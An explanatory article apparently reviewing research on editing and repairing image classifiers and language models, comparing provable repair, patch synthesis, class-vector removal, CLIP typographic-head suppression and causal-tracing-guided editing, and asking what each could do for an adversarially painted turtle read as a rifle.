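Editing clearly beats fine-tuning here. Retraining usually loses less accuracy, but it needs the original training data, which a hospital may not have. The paper's mathematical guarantees against damage apply to the 500 images but not to the test images, some of which the edited networks got wrong. The liver test has only 141 images, so a loss of 4.25 points is about six images.

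The "errors fixed" are the images the developer used to make the edit. The network might still misclassify a new image of the same condition.

### Repairs that come with a proof

When programmers correct a line of code, they can be sure that it now handles the case that failed. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a way to edit a trained network with a similar guarantee, that it will correctly classify every image on a given list.

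A trained network is hard to edit directly because each weight affects both the size of a unit's sum and whether that sum is positive, which determines whether the unit outputs anything. As a weight changes, units switch on and off, so finding the right weights for even one layer is impractical.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore use two copies of the network. The first keeps its old weights and determines which units are on. The second computes the scores using that on-off pattern, and the developer edits only this copy. For a given picture, the scores then change in proportion to any changes within a single layer, so a requirement such as "fox squirrel must score higher than sea lion" becomes a linear inequality. A standard method called linear programming finds the smallest change to that layer that meets all the requirements, or proves that none exists.

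In their toy example, a network outputs −0.5 for one input and −1 for another, and the outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are changes to three of the weights, the outputs become

$$-0.5 - 0.5a \qquad \text{and} \qquad -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c$$

The first output needs $a$ to be at least 0.6. With $a = 0.6$, the smallest total change comes from $b = 1.13$ and $c = 0$.

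Researchers tested direct editing on SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network that they had reduced to nine labels. They used 752 photos from ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of difficult natural photos. Before editing, the network classified 18.6% of them correctly.

| Method | Listed photos right afterwards | Accuracy lost on ordinary photos (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, best layer | 100% | 5.3 | 8.5 minutes |
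| Fine-tuning, first setting | 100% | 15.4 | 82 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, second setting | 100% | 13.4 | 153 minutes |

The repair was possible in seven of the ten layers. The solver proved it impossible in two others and ran out of time on one. The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 5.3 points, a third of the loss from fine-tuning, but this still raised the error rate from 6.4% to 11.7%. The repaired network also runs both copies, which roughly doubles the arithmetic for each picture.

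Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test the repaired network on new difficult photos because they saw no feature common to the 752 photos that a repair could generalise from. Further training on some difficult photos had hardly helped with the rest, so there is little reason to expect the repair to help with new ones.

The method can also cover infinitely many pictures if they lie on a line or a plane. For instance, all the pictures between a clear handwritten digit and a foggy version of it lie on a line. After a repair of 100 such lines, a digit classifier's accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits rose 46 points, from 19.5% to 65.5%, and its accuracy on clear digits fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning did better on both counts with one setting (a gain of 60 points and a loss of 3.2) and worse on both with another (a gain of 37.7 points and a loss of 31.4). The method's advantage here is that its result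 is proven for every picture on the repaired lines, but it doesn't reliably beat fine-tuning on other pictures.

An attacker can usually choose any picture within a box that has as many dimensions as the picture has numbers, and lines and planes cover only a thin slice of that box. Earlier provable methods check the corners of the region to be repaired, but a box around one 224-by-224 photo has 2 to the power of 150,528 corners. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) avoids checking corners by adding a small extra network, a patch, for each listed picture. Verification software computes an upper limit on how far any wrong label's score can exceed the right label's within the box, and training adjusts the patch until that limit rules out a wrong label anywhere in the box. Chi and colleagues report that this succeeded in every case they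 tried, on several datasets.

This method doesn't change the original weights. A separate check decides whether a new picture falls inside one of the boxes and, if so, switches on the matching patch. For pictures outside every box, the program picks patches by a rule of thumb, without any proof.

### Pictures the developer did not list

Fixing one reported case of an ordinary software bug usually fixes all the cases like it. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how far this holds for edits to image models. They collected 2,354 photos that a vision transformer was likely to get wrong, sorted them into 16 groups by type of error, such as volleyball labelled as basketball, and added two groups of AI-generated pictures. After editing the network to correct one picture, they tested it on the rest of that picture's group and on 2,071 unrelated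 pictures near the boundary between two labels, where side effects would show up first.

Most editing methods corrected the chosen picture nearly 100% of the time, but they had trouble correcting the rest of the group without disturbing the unrelated pictures. Methods that corrected more of the group tended to disturb more of the unrelated pictures. The best method, which trains a second network to choose which weights to change, reduced this trade-off but did not remove it. Using two or three pictures from the group instead of one gave better results.

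Yang and colleagues designed their method to fix one error at a time, and it worked poorly on many at once. When the X-Edit team applied it to the 93 skin images, it fixed 77 of them but lowered test accuracy by 28 points.

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repairing a whole type of error. The method starts with misclassified pictures that share a type of mistake, such as one class labelled as another. It scores the weights in part of a vision transformer by how much they seem to contribute to the mistake. It then searches for new values for the highest-scoring weights, favouring values that correct the mistake and preserve correct answers. Across 18 types of mistake, it corrected 74.7% of cases on average, and 95.2% for the easiest type. An earlier method corrected 17.1%. A repair took about eight minutes.

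This improves on fixing pictures one by one, because the developers tested the repair on pictures that the search had not used. But each test set had only 8 to 42 misclassified pictures, so the figure for any one type is rough. The new pictures also came from the same collection as the old ones, and nobody had chosen them to defeat the repair.

Editing facts in language models runs into the same difficulty. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes failures to generalise as widely reported, but attributes them to the usual way of making edits rather than to a fixed limit of the task.

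### Switching off what the network has learned

A developer can also try to remove an association instead of replacing it. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, measure how fine-tuning changes a network's response to one class. They average the numbers that reach the last layer for pictures of the class, once before fine-tuning and once after, and take the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this difference makes the network forget the class.

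On handwritten digits, accuracy on the forgotten digit fell from 99.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the others fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. On one set of satellite photos the network also forgot the chosen classes completely, but on another it still recognised them 28.2% of the time. Making a network forget a class changes what it computes, whereas Google hid the label "gorilla" from its users. With either approach, the program also stops recognising real examples of the class.

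Kim and Do used the same arithmetic to remove the effect of snow instead of a class, by subtracting the difference between pictures of objects in snow and pictures of the same objects without it. On seven snowy classes with 20 photos each, the accuracy of one vision transformer rose from 55.2% to 72.7%.

The most thorough tests of removal concern written words in CLIP. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and in each layer, units called attention heads set how much information each patch contributes. According to *Dyslexify* (2025), attention heads add information about written words, which appears abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers. The paper's defence removes those heads. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed learned features for text instead, which raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one set of misleading pictures but by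 only 4 and 6 percentage points on two others.

In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, reported a method that finds text-reading heads without labelled pictures and stops them from looking at the patches. No weights change. These are averages over five CLIP models:

| Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
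| Ordinary photos | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| Misleading words, RTA-100 set | 55.1% | 69.9% |
| Misleading words, Disentangling set | 45.6% | 82.4% |
| Misleading words, PAINT set | 55.1% | 70.9% |

A variant that acts only when a head's output is unusually strong cuts the loss on ordinary photos to 0.2 points, but it also reduces the gain.

Removal works here because CLIP's ability to read is concentrated in a small number of heads, and because people know in advance to look for that ability. Vulnerability to an adversarial pattern is harder to remove, because the pattern may work through hundreds of features at once. Switching them all off would also remove much of the network's ability to process ordinary photos.

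*DeepProv* (2025) edits small networks to make them resist adversarial examples. Editing one layer of a digit classifier raised its accuracy under a many-step attack from 3.5% to 65.8% and barely changed its accuracy on clean digits. Edits made for one attack often gave partial protection against others, but less against more complex attacks. Many other defences have shown similar gains until someone designed an attack for them.

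### Does finding the place help?

A programmer looks for the faulty line because that is the line to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact also shows where to edit it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly, such as that Paris is in France.

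Researchers used causal tracing to find where the model stores a fact. They added noise to the word "Paris" until the model no longer answered "France", then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brought back the answer, they counted the fact as stored there. They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one update, to replace the fact with a false one at various layers.

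At layer 6, the edit achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and it achieved more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. If tracing identified the right place to edit, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was stronger. But the correlation was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

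This is probably because information passes through many layers on its way to the answer, so a change at any of several points can override it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored something. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of the task designed to match tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

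Their result concerns facts in a language model and may not hold for image classifiers. Yang and colleagues found that ROME showed little promise on vision transformers. They chose which layers to edit by testing ten groups of three and keeping the best, then trained a network to pick weights within them. When the edit could change fewer than about 1.65% of the model's weights, these choices clearly beat random ones. The choice of weights therefore matters, but they found good ones by trying out edits rather than by locating where the network stores a concept such as "volleyball".

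X-Edit still uses causal tracing to pick three layers for each image. Its good results don't show that the tracing helped, because edits to GPT-J worked at layers that tracing would not have picked.

### Editing the turtle

Nobody in these studies edited InceptionV3 to recognise the turtle, but it is fairly clear what each method would offer.

A developer could follow Santurkar and colleagues, photograph the painted turtle and a plain one in the same pose, and change a layer so that its output for the painted shell matches its output for the plain shell. This would probably correct the classification of this turtle in many poses, because the same painted pattern appears in every photo. A new pattern would give the layer a different input, so the edit might not work on it, and attackers could use the edited weights to search for such a pattern.

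If the solver found a solution, provable repair could guarantee the right label for every photo on a list, such as the 82 in which the printed turtle read as a rifle. The guarantee would not cover a new photo. The boxes that Chi and colleagues use would not help much, since moving the camera slightly to the left would take the photo out of the box. The set of all photos of repainted turtles is also not a box, a line or a plane, so before a solver could prove anything about it, someone would have to describe in numbers every shell pattern, angle and light in which a person would still see a turtle.

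No result on image models covers an open-ended class like that. The edits work on an association that someone can name, such as snow on roads or a written word, or on a list of specific pictures and others very close to them. The repairs in *RepTran* extend somewhat further, to new pictures with the same kind of mistake, but not to pictures an attacker has made to get past the repair.

Removing the class "rifle" with the method of Kim and Do would stop the network from labeling the turtle a rifle. The network would then choose among its remaining labels, and the most common label for the printed turtle after "rifle" was "revolver".
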